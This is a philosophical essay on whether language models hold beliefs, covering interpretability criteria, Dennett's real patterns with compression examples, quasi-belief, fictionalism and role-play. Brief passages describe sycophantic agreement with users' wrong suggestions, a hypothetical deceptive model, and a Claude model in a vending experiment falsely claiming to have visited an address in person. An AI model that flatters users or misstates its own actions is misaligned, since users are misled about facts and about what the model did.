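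Chalmers observes that most theories rely on information (what causes a state) or on use (what the state causes). Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Many philosophers therefore combine the two, as do the following tests for neural networks.

### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a model's inputs:

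- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

She illustrates the need for them with an imagined mistake. The language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation requires that the activations distinguish nouns from verbs, that the model use this distinction when it classifies sentences, and that the activations wrongly mark "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could test the explanation by changing the activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then classified the sentence as grammatical, that would be evidence for the explanation.

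Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She is also concerned with representations in parts of a system, and a system could have many of these without believing anything.

Yetman objects that Harding's criteria tie a representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help to explain any trip across the city, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. He also rejects the third criterion, which Harding includes because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. An inaccurate representation need not lead to failure, since a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is right only about the highways. But the third criterion is needed for belief, because beliefs can be false.

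### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when an inner state is enough like a belief that treating it as one is useful. They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

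Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state be mostly true on subjects where they expect the model to have true beliefs. If the state expresses credences, they should score them by a rule that rewards high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the requirement to Davidson's principle of charity. But accuracy alone cannot identify belief, because researchers have to test it on settled questions, where truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

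Coherence requires that the marks fit together. Sentences with the same meaning should get the same mark, a sentence and its denial should get opposite marks, and the method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent state should not mark both as likely. Many other properties of sentences also meet this requirement, such as being believed by most Westerners.

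Uniformity requires that the same method decode the state across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job candidates. Researchers could then read the model's beliefs on subjects where they do not already know the answer.

Use requires that the model tend to draw on the state in the way appropriate to a belief when it produces text. To test this, researchers can push the activations toward "false" and see whether the output changes as it should. For example, a model that no longer represents umbrellas as keeping people dry might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain. Use is hard to test in general because the effects of a belief depend on the rest of the system. A model trying to deceive someone benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will say different things. Goldstein and Levinstein add that if a state guides behavior under one prompt but not another, it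 is doubtful that the state counts as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable the state must be over time. They also see no need for a separate misrepresentation condition, since a state that marks claims as true can mark a false claim as true.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers find a direction, *T*, in the model's activations and convert its strength into a number between 0 and 1. For settled statements about landmarks, this number is above 0.5 for 96 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones, so it accurately separates true statements from false ones.

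*T* is also coherent. It is 0.96 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", 0.95 for "Paris is where the Eiffel Tower stands" and 0.06 for "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris". It is 0.95 for "The Colosseum is in Rome". Given these values, the probability that the tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome must be between 0.91 and 0.95, and *T* is 0.93 for this claim.

Uniformity is a different matter. *T* sorts 88 percent of statements about arithmetic correctly, but on medicine it does no better than chance.

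To test whether the model uses *T*, the researchers lower *T* whenever the model processes the tower's location. The model then answers that it isn't sure where the tower is, but it still books a trip to Paris when the user asks it to arrange the visit.

*T* therefore affects what the model says about the tower, but there is no evidence that it guides the booking. An interpretationist who had seen only the unaltered model might have used one belief to explain and correctly predict both the answer and the booking. If *T* alone produces the answer and another state alone produces the booking, a strict internal realist would reject that explanation. A functionalist could still say that the two states together make up the belief, but would have to show that they work together, for example that both change when the model learns that the tower has moved. If lowering *T* had also changed the booking,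 *T* would have been a much better candidate for the belief, and its failure on medicine would have mattered less.

*T* could be accurate and still represent popular opinion rather than truth. Suppose that *T* is high for "Bats are blind", which is false but widely believed. The model may share the mistake, or *T* may track what people commonly say. To test this, the researchers could lower *T* for this sentence and give the model two tasks. The change should affect the model's advice on whether bats would notice a silent, moving light if *T* represents truth, and its guess about how people would answer a quiz question on whether bats are blind if *T* represents popular opinion.

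### Why should a mind be built like ours?

Critics accuse internal realism of chauvinism, that is, of denying minds to systems merely because they are built differently from us. Suppose an alien species traded with us, argued with us and kept its promises, and biologists then found nothing like sentences in the aliens' heads. Few people would conclude that the aliens had never believed anything. This is a serious problem for the strict version, at least if it is meant to cover every possible mind.

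A functionalist can reply that the weaker version requires only that some state or set of states play the role of the belief, whatever their material or format. The aliens would lack beliefs only if nothing inside them played that role, and it would then be unclear how they managed to trade and argue.

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements, uniformity is the most open to the charge. A model might track truth in one way for claims about cities and in another for claims about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of truth. They also accept that many accounts of belief require no inner representation of truth. They defend uniformity on practical grounds, arguing that researchers have little behavioral evidence about language models but excellent access to their internals, and that a uniform state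 would be far easier to read. The point about behavioral evidence is weaker now that coding agents carry out long tasks. The rest of the defense explains why researchers should hope to find a uniform state, but how easily people can read a state has no bearing on whether the model has it. A lack of uniformity is therefore a reason to doubt the probe before doubting that the model has beliefs.

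## Real patterns: beliefs as regularities that shorten a description

An internal realist can identify a belief with a state inside the believer. An interpretationist cannot point to anything so definite, and critics suspect that she has only a convenient way of talking. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that beliefs are real in much the way that centers of gravity are. A center of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody would find by cutting an object open, but physicists rely on it because it captures something about real forces. Other points are defined just as precisely but are useless, such as Dennett's example of the center of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. He uses the idea of a pattern to explain why beliefs are more like centers of gravity than like the lost-sock center.

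### Bars in the noise

Dennett presents six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which should give five black bars. It also added random noise. The bars are almost perfect in one picture, but nobody can see them in the noisiest.

Suppose someone wants to send one of these pictures to a friend who must reproduce it exactly. She can always send a bit map, which gives the color of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For the almost perfect picture, she can use far fewer bits by sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a short list of exceptions. The list gets longer as the pictures get noisier. For the noisiest one, her message will usually be slightly longer than the bit map, because she uses bits to describe the bars and then more bits to cancel them.

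The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter does not count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names 900 bits long.

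This test gives interpretationists a firmer standard than usefulness does, because a pattern can pass it without being useful to anyone. If someone converted a noisy picture of bars into a string of hexadecimal digits, readers would not see the bars or have any use for the pattern, but the shorter description would still exist. In the same way, a language model could have beliefs that no one had ever attributed to it. An attribution that users liked because it made the model pleasant to talk to could also fail the test.

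Dennett still leaves observers some choice. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a longer rule and expects errors only 5 percent of the time. Brown must work harder for each prediction, so Jones can place more bets. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that either is wrong about the pattern.

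### A thousand answers

Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions about landmarks, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". A plain list of the model's answers takes 1 bit per answer, or 1,000 bits in total. Now suppose the recipient already has the questions and a good encyclopedia, and the sender interprets the model charitably, as believing whatever the encyclopedia supports. She can then send the rule "it says what it believes" and a list of the exceptions. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits.

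Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, explains this kind of sum as a total description length. It consists of the bits for a model of the data plus the bits for whatever that model gets wrong. The entropy formula gives the second cost. If a fraction *p* of the answers are exceptions, an efficient code spends on average this many bits per answer:

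*H*(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

Such a code uses more bits for rare events than for common ones. With 5 percent exceptions, each of the 50 exceptions takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, and each of the other 950 answers takes about 0.074 bits. The total is about 216 + 70 = 286 bits. Listing the position of every exception would take about 10 bits per exception, or about 500 bits in total.

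| Exceptions | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 286 | 336 | 664 |
| 30% | 50 | 881 | 931 | 69 |
| 40% | 50 | 971 | 1,021 | −21 |

At 40 percent, the rule takes more bits to state than it saves, so it no longer compresses the answers. The threshold is about 37 percent, but it depends on the amount of data. Even at 40 percent, the rule saves about 0.03 bits per answer, so after roughly 1,700 answers it would make up for the 50 bits needed to state it. Exactly 50 percent is the only rate at which the rule would never help, since a model that gave the wrong answer 95 percent of the time would be as predictable as one that gave the right answer 95 percent of the time.

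The rule takes so few bits only because the recipient can work out the beliefs from the encyclopedia. If the sender had to list the model's beliefs, that would take another 1,000 bits, which would cancel the saving. Beliefs shorten a description when they follow from something simpler, such as what is true, what the model has read or what else it believes. This gives Davidson and Dennett a good reason to insist on charity, besides the need to get interpretation started.

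### From gliders to a chess player

Dots on a page don't change, so Dennett moves on to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbors. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the next state of the grid perfectly.

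Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider, a shape of five cells, moves diagonally across the grid. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict roughly what will happen without calculating each cell, though stray debris may spoil the prediction. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from such parts and have it play chess. Predicting its next move from the basic rule would mean calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, but someone who took the intentional stance could often work out the likely move in her head.

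An internal realist may object that a pattern only summarizes what happens and cannot make anything happen. Dennett thinks this objection depends on too narrow a notion of cause. He counts something as a cause if experimenters can vary it and doing so reliably changes what happens next. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free, while the color of the letters matters much less. Researchers could test the travel-booking model by rewording a message about the tower and then changing its meaning. If the booking changed with the meaning but not with the wording, Dennett could say that the model's belief made a difference, though an internal realist would still want to know which internal state was responsible.

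In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman warns that the Game of Life is misleading in another way. The only evidence for a glider is the cells, whereas scientists usually accept an object because it shows up in several independent kinds of data. Some physicists accepted atoms only after different methods of counting them gave matching results. By this standard, we would have more reason to think a belief was real if it showed up in a model's answers, bookings and activations than if it showed up only in its answers.

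### Five views of the pattern

Dennett places five philosophers on a scale by what they think the pattern of belief is. Fodor, whom he calls an "industrial-strength" realist, is at one end. Fodor expects the pattern in behavior to have a clearer counterpart in the brain, where orderly, sentence-like states produce our actions and errors then blur the result. The program that printed the bars similarly followed a clean rule and then added noise.

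Dennett shows that a very different process can produce nearly the same picture. He starts with black dots that cluster around five vertical lines and thin out on either side. He then repeatedly picks three dots in a column at random and gives all three the color of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerge, although no step specifies where a bar ends. Dennett and Churchland suspect that something similar makes beliefs seem sharp, since people have to put their complicated brain states into separate words. A language model has to produce separate words too, so its crisp statement that the tower is in Paris is weak evidence that the state behind it is equally crisp.

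Davidson comes next on the scale, followed by Dennett, who calls his view mild realism. Both think that attributing beliefs is an indirect way of measuring a complicated set of dispositions, and that beliefs are real enough if the measurements predict well. They disagree about rival interpretations. Davidson compares two equally good interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the difference can be more serious. Jones and Brown might attribute different beliefs to Ella and sometimes predict different actions. Each might be right in some of these cases, with no regularity in his successes that would help either improve his account. Dennett would then say that the patterns they describe are both real and that no deeper fact makes one of them her real beliefs.

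The same could happen with a language model. One interpreter might say that it wants to give true answers but is sometimes wrong about the facts. Another might say that it wants to please users and that the truth usually pleases them. If the two accounts were equally long and had equally many exceptions, though on different questions, neither would compress the model's answers better than the other.

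Richard Rorty, the next philosopher on the scale, thinks that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett answers that sailors off the coast of Maine do better with an up-to-date chart of that coast than with a road map of Kansas because the chart is accurate. He would explain the success of everyday psychology the same way.

Paul Churchland is at the far end, denying that beliefs exist and expecting neuroscience to replace them with something better. Dennett accepts that neuroscience could predict some of what everyday psychology treats as noise, but expects the extra accuracy to require far too much calculation. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks that this misses Churchland's aim, which is a complete explanation without noise, however long it takes. Champagne still sides with Dennett, because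 even astronomers use Newton's laws to compress the planets' positions instead of just recording them. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to compression as such.

### Reading the pattern off the machine

If the data are a machine's answers, Dennett's test gives the same result for any two machines that answer alike. Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes a test that can distinguish such machines, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. For a language model, the interpretation would be a program that takes the model's physical states, including its activations, and returns its beliefs and desires. The shorter the program can be, the stronger the case that the model really has them.

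The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a researcher, uses a dead salmon to illustrate the danger of reading too much into data. To warn neuroscientists of this danger, researchers put the salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal in its brain that correlated with taking another's perspective. An interpreter of language models faces the same risk. She could find the belief that the tower is in Paris in any network by writing a program long enough to list which activations count as that belief, but the belief would then come more from her program than from the network.

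Suppose two models give the same 1,000 answers. In the first, a single direction in the activations separates the claims the model accepts from those it rejects. If that direction consists of 4,000 numbers of 8 bits each, a program that reads the model's beliefs from its activations needs about 32,000 bits and a little code. In the second, the program needs a different direction for every claim, or about 32 million bits, and no shorter method exists. Dennett's test does not distinguish the models, because their answers compress equally well, but Millhouse's strongly favors the first. The interpreter could shorten the program by treating each answer as a belief, but it would then be unfaithful, because it would mistake lies for beliefs and miss the beliefs behind actions such as making a booking.

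A faithful interpretation should also get causes right. Millhouse's earlier criterion for physical computation (abstract on PhilPeople) matches a program's inputs to interventions on the physical system and requires the interpretation to preserve what would happen under them. If this criterion were extended to belief, removing the state that the interpreter reads as a belief would have to change the model's behavior in the same way as losing the belief. Inner structure would then help determine whether the model has the belief, whereas for Dennett it only helps explain how the pattern arises.

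Millhouse's test also gives a better reason for Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement than their practical one. A single probe that works across all subjects gives a shorter interpretation than a separate probe for each, whether or not anyone has found it. But this makes uniformity a matter of degree, so a model that needs ten probes would be a better example of a believer than one that needs a thousand. A strict internal realist would want more, since a short program might read beliefs from states that had no separate effects.

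Millhouse's view still faces a milder charge of chauvinism. Suppose reading beliefs off the trading aliens' brains took an extraordinarily long program. Dennett could still count the aliens as believers without hesitation, but Millhouse would have to treat them as poorer examples of believers than us. That seems wrong if they reason as well as we do.

### Too many patterns

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that there are far too many patterns for either test to sort. He writes a dataset as *E* = *A* + *R*, where *A* is any series of the same length as *E* and *R* is the difference between them. Since *A* can be any such series, there are infinitely many ways to divide the data into pattern and noise. Scientists also use several of these divisions at once. Measurements of sea level show a bulge at the equator from the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven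 gravity, and a difference of about 20 centimeters between the two ends of the Panama Canal from causes such as tides and currents. Someone who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

McAllister argues that compression cannot pick out the real patterns, because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else affects the data. For example, a model's beliefs might influence its answers in two experiments, but in one of them the prompt might also tell it to play a forgetful tourist. A rule based on those beliefs could then compress the answers in one experiment but not the other, even though the beliefs were the same. He says predictive success cannot pick out the real patterns either, because patterns with very different amounts of noise can support good predictions, and any cutoff would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are,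 in which case calling belief a real pattern would tell us almost nothing about it.

Petersen, in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations*, answers an earlier version of this argument by requiring that a pattern shorten the description even when the description includes the noise. Almost all of McAllister's divisions fail this condition. A random series of 1,000 answers would differ from the model's about half the time, so the sender would need about 1,000 bits for the series and about another 1,000 for the exceptions.

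Several patterns may still pass, and not all of them are interesting. Petersen notes that a surplus of 1s over 0s is enough to make a long series compressible. Suppose that the model gives the true answer 70 percent of the time and also says "yes" 70 percent of the time, because it tends to agree with people. The belief rule shortens the total to 931 bits, but a rule based only on the surplus of "yes" answers shortens it to 891, if the rule itself takes 10 bits.

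But the two rules work best together. The model says "yes" to 90 percent of the questions whose true answer is "yes" and to 50 percent of the others. Given both facts, its answers take about 735 bits to describe, and the rules add 60, for a total of about 795. Petersen's account allows for this because he treats such patterns as partial explanations that can complement each other as well as compete.

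Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross wanted a definition that would exclude superfluous patterns. Their 2007 definition, which Suñé and Martínez quote and criticize in *Real patterns and indispensability*, says that a real pattern must support predictions about new cases and must not be replaceable by a more economical pattern. McAllister objects that this allows only one real pattern per dataset, for no good reason. Suñé and Martínez object that it allows too many, since adding random digits to a real pattern produces a longer one that still qualifies. They propose to discard a pattern only if a simpler one already supplies all its information about the data.

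The belief rule in the example still qualifies after this repair, because it saves another 96 bits even when the sender has already mentioned the surplus of "yes". Beliefs attributed to ELIZA would not qualify if its script already accounted for its replies and were simpler than any account of its beliefs. A language model's weights determine how likely it is to give each answer, but they are far longer than an account of its beliefs, so they don't make that account redundant.

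None of these replies settles which data to use. Suñé and Martínez point out that one can make any random series a real pattern by inventing a dataset that contains it twice, so they require the data to come from actual research. Even real data can mislead, since a researcher who asks only about landmarks might find a pattern of belief that disappears when she asks about medicine. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks critics who invent perverse patterns expect too much of the definition, which should not by itself determine which substantive examples to accept. That seems right, but an interpretationist then needs to show that beliefs which compress one set of answers also help describe answers to new questions and other kinds of behavior, such as bookings.

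### Believing in some ways and not in others

Eric Schwitzgebel offers another middle position, one that relies on neither compression nor inner representations. On his account, to believe something is to fit closely enough its "dispositional stereotype", the set of dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge if she wants a beer, say there is some if a guest asks, infer that she needn't go to the shop, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. She doesn't need all these dispositions, and an ordinary excuse can explain why one fails to show. For example, she may not mention the beer because she wants it for herself.

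Many people fit a stereotype only in part. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Juliet, a professor, sincerely argues that people of all races are equally intelligent, but her everyday reactions to students do not fit what she says. Schwitzgebel thinks the question of whether she believes it has no yes-or-no answer, and that once we have described how she argues, reacts and judges in different situations, there is no further fact to discover. He also denies that a middling credence would capture her state, because she argues with complete confidence even though her reactions don't match.

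The hypothetical model that still booked Paris after the researchers lowered *T* would be another in-between case. An internal realist has to ask whether some state or combination of states should be called the belief. Schwitzgebel can say that the altered model resembles a believer when it books but not when it answers questions, without having to settle whether any state is the belief.

Precise description is still useful. Suppose that 300 of the model's 1,000 answers break the belief rule. If they are scattered at random, the total is 931 bits. But if they occur exactly when the user has first suggested a wrong answer, the sender can add "unless the user has suggested a wrong answer", using perhaps 30 bits, and the total falls to 80. A belief that seemed to have 30 percent noise turns out to be a regular set of dispositions. Schwitzgebel's advice to describe in-between cases in detail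 is most valuable when the exceptions follow a pattern like this.

An internal realist can say that the dispositions in a stereotype go together because one stored representation produces them. They go together often enough in people that Schwitzgebel can take this for granted, but he can't be as sure of it in language models. A model that can complete "A is B" but not "B is A" has one disposition without another, which seldom happens with this pair in people, and we can't tell from the human stereotype how much that matters. The stereotype also includes feelings such as surprise, so a system without feelings could fit only part of it. Whether that is close enough to count as believing depends partly on how strictly people choose to use the word.

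## Views that avoid choosing between the two

Several philosophers try to make definite claims about the attitudes of language models without first settling how strictly to use the word "belief". The simplest way is to use a different word.

### Quasi-beliefs and generalized attitudes

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems people chat with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He takes these agents to be virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behavior is interpretable, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists use the same condition to define belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief, and he calls the result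 quasi-interpretivism. An interpretationist and an internal realist can therefore agree that the travel-booking model quasi-believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and predict where it will send people without first settling whether it believes this.

Chalmers takes a similar approach in his work on interpretability, using what he calls generalized propositional attitudes. A thermostat may not believe or want anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He counts both states as generalized attitudes, along with a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can be right or wrong although it isn't structured like a sentence. These attitudes are less tied to behavior than quasi-beliefs are. Chalmers describes them as representations and goals, and he wants researchers to look for them in both a system's mechanisms and its behavior.

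He also suspects that there are several notions close to the ordinary notion of belief, which he calls "belief1", "belief2" and so on, and that disputes about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. Suppose that belief1 requires only the right behavior, while belief2 also requires the right inner state. Two people who agree that a model has belief1 but not belief2 can then disagree only about which notion to call "belief". Choosing a definition would not, however, settle a disagreement about whether the model has the inner state.

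Congdon's main objection is that a system needs too little to have a quasi-belief. Chalmers himself grants that it needs little, since a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. Congdon adds that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not seem to be one of degree. He thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief, and that the new word only postpones that decision.

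The objection that belief is attributed too easily is the weaker of the two. Even if the word applies to vacuum cleaners, it can fail to apply to many other things. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that a model could fail. The researchers gave a model many different prompts about each of many cases and asked whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, was enough to reconstruct its answers. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 80 percent should also recommend an umbrella and refuse to bet at even odds that the day will be dry. If its answers were inconsistent, no such number would predict them. The researchers conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models, at least in the decision problems they studied, which they admit are a very limited part of what people use models for.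 They also found that the probabilities these models state in words are relatively good measurements of the underlying number.

ELIZA might well fail a test like this. It also has few or no quasi-desires if an "appropriate" scheme has to meet Lederman and Mahowald's standards for a good interpretation.

The term "quasi-belief", however, postpones the question of whether the model really believes anything. It is enough for predicting which city the model will book, but not for deciding whether the model lied to someone, if lying requires saying what one really believes to be false.

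Congdon also points out that a single instruction to act as a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and he doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. Chalmers compares prompt-dependent answers to Schwitzgebel's in-between cases and suggests that the model may have beliefs relative to a context. But it's also natural to say that a model told to act as a villain is only acting, and that its quasi-beliefs haven't changed.

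### Playing a believer

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies this idea to all our conversations with chatbots. He argues that their outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe that users play. The game is what Kendall Walton calls "prop-oriented". For example, someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot in order to say where Crotone really is. Likewise, a user can pretend that a chatbot has told her where the Eiffel Tower is and learn where it really is, much as she can learn the temperature from a thermometer that asserts nothing.

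The case for fictionalism starts from a link between meaning and intention. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the outputs could have literal meanings only if the models had certain kinds of intentions, which they cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald use much the same link in the opposite direction, arguing from the reference of new names to intentions in the model. The link itself favors neither side, so people have to decide whether they are more confident that a name such as "Marion Starlight" refers or that the model intends nothing. Fictionalism makes it easier to deny that the name refers, because it explains why readers would think it does.

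Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about large language models*, which first appeared in 2022, warns that talking with a language model can create the illusion of being with a thinking creature. People learn language by living with other speakers in a shared world, whereas a language model is a mathematical model of how tokens are distributed in human text. In 2023, he and his colleagues suggested that we can keep using words such as "believes" and "wants" by applying them to a character the system is playing. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that they avoid strong claims about whether the underlying system has a mind. He uses their idea to construct a bolder view, on which such attributions are useful but false.

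Role-play is a good description of some of what models say about themselves. In an experiment at Anthropic, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small vending business. It claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could do neither, so nobody could have used these supposed beliefs and intentions to predict its behavior. Its training text is full of people saying such things, which is enough to explain why it said them.

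Shevlin's more serious objection, which he says Shanahan and his colleagues also recognize, is that role-play normally requires a player. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor really intends him to. We can predict fictional characters because authors and actors, who have minds, work out how the characters would behave. If a language model has no attitudes of its own, its characters' predictability needs another explanation. One candidate is that the model combines patterns from many people's writing. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it. He thinks the comparison suits models that have only been through pretraining, since they drift from one voice to another. It suits current assistants less well, because they keep a stable personality while they search the web, examine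 a user's photographs and work with other agents.

A model's actions can help distinguish playing a believer from being one. Suppose a user asks the travel-booking model to play a guide who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the guide tells her that the tower is a short walk from the Colosseum. She then asks for a real ticket to see it. If the model books a ticket in Paris, the talk about Rome was only a performance, and something other than the guide's opinion controlled the booking. If the model books one in Rome, it is much harder to say that it was only playing, because the guide's opinion has affected a real purchase.

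This test requires a difference between how a system behaves in a role and how it behaves outside it. In ordinary use there may be no such difference, because the model's answer, its booking and its correction of the user all fit the belief that the tower is in Paris. Anyone who still says the model is only playing a believer has to say what it lacks. They would be reasoning as an interpretationist if they named a further behavior, or as an internal realist if they named an inner state. So role-play explains the villain and the blue blazer, but it doesn't settle the original dispute for the ordinary case.

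### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that people should start from what they can plainly observe. If someone asks ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it correctly. If someone asks for a plan for a weekend in Paris, it makes one. From such observations they argue step by step:

- Anything that reliably and correctly answers a range of questions on a topic knows things about it.
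- Anything that knows things believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions.
- Anything that performs actions has intentions, and so has goals.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. Someone could accept that the model answered a question but deny that it knew anything. They reply that we infer knowledge from answers when we test students, and that refusing to do so only for machines is special pleading.

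Cappelen and Dever treat a model's behavior as evidence that it has beliefs, which does not require a theory of what belief is. They insist that they are not functionalists, because they do not claim that having beliefs consists in behaving a certain way. Philosophers have imagined systems that behave like us but have no minds. These examples threaten views that identify mind with behavior or functional role, but they do much less damage to an argument from evidence, which can be strong without being conclusive. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife has good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent.

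A skeptic may deny the starting point and say that the model only seems to understand. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are extremely good at distinguishing things that have minds from things that don't. They would put the success rate well above 99 percent, since people hardly ever mistake objects such as refrigerators for thinkers. ELIZA fooled some people, but not for long. In one transcript, a vice-president who did not know he was typing to ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

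Refrigerators were not built to sound like people, so our success in judging that they lack minds does not show how well we would judge systems trained on human conversation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain thing has a mind, and that people see minds in 99 percent of the things that have them and 1 percent of the things that don't. Learning that people see a mind in this thing should raise her confidence to 99 percent. But if people would see minds in 90 percent of mindless systems trained on human conversation, the same judgment about such a system should raise her confidence only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52 percent. The 90 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Cappelen and Dever consider a related worry, that we may be good at recognizing people rather than minds in general. They reply that we readily attribute mental states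 to fictional creatures with very different bodies, but this shows only that we are willing to make such attributions, not that they would be correct.

They still have a strong point about correct answers. Imitation explains why a model sounds knowledgeable about Paris, but it is a weaker explanation of why the model's weekend plan works. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the more cautious conclusion that everyday practice gives a defeasible basis for attributing undemanding states such as knowledge, belief and desire, while consciousness calls for greater caution. Observations of this kind don't seem able to support much more than that.

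### Attributions that shape behavior

On the mindshaping view, which the philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have developed for people, attributions of mental states chiefly regulate behavior, whereas everyone discussed so far assumes they are meant to describe a real or fictional mind. A parent who tells a child "you don't want to hit your sister" is often teaching the child what to want. Adults regulate one another in a similar way. If a woman says she believes the museum is open but then refuses to go because it will be closed, her friends can complain, and she will usually change her plans or take back what she said.

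Fodor's argument for internal realism, as Shevlin notes, was that everyday psychology predicts people so well because beliefs and desires really exist as distinct structures in the brain. Mindshaping offers another explanation, which is that people work at being predictable by trying to live up to what others say about them.

Something like this happens with language models. Developers decide that an assistant should be helpful, harmless and honest, then train it until it behaves that way. The description "it wants to help" was part of their plan before anyone could have observed behavior that fit it. Users also shape a model when they point out a mistake and it revises its answer.

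The best objection is that attributions can shape a system without settling what mental states it ends up with. Suppose a user keeps insisting that the model believes the tower is in Rome, and it begins to agree. Her attribution has changed what the model says, but it might keep booking trips to Paris for people who want to see the tower. Deciding whether she has changed its belief then requires an account of belief, which the mindshaping view was supposed to make less urgent. It's also doubtful that a model takes on a commitment as the woman with the museum does. Training changes its weights whether or not it treats anything as a reason, and a user's correction may not carry over to the next conversation.

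### Shevlin's frameworks and the place of inner evidence

Shevlin sorts views by whether AI systems have mental states and whether it is appropriate for users to attribute such states to them. On the "mindless machines" framework, the answer to both questions is no. On the "mere roleplay" framework, which includes Mallory's fictionalism, the attributions are false but appropriate as a way of understanding the system. On the "minimal cognitive agents" framework, AI systems have limited beliefs and desires that come in degrees. Cappelen and Dever go further and describe a full agent. Quasi-interpretivism fits either the roleplay or the minimal agents framework, because it endorses a kind of attribution and leaves open whether the mental states are real. Mindshaping hardly fits the scheme, since its defenders would first ask how attributing a belief affects the system and the person attributing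 it.

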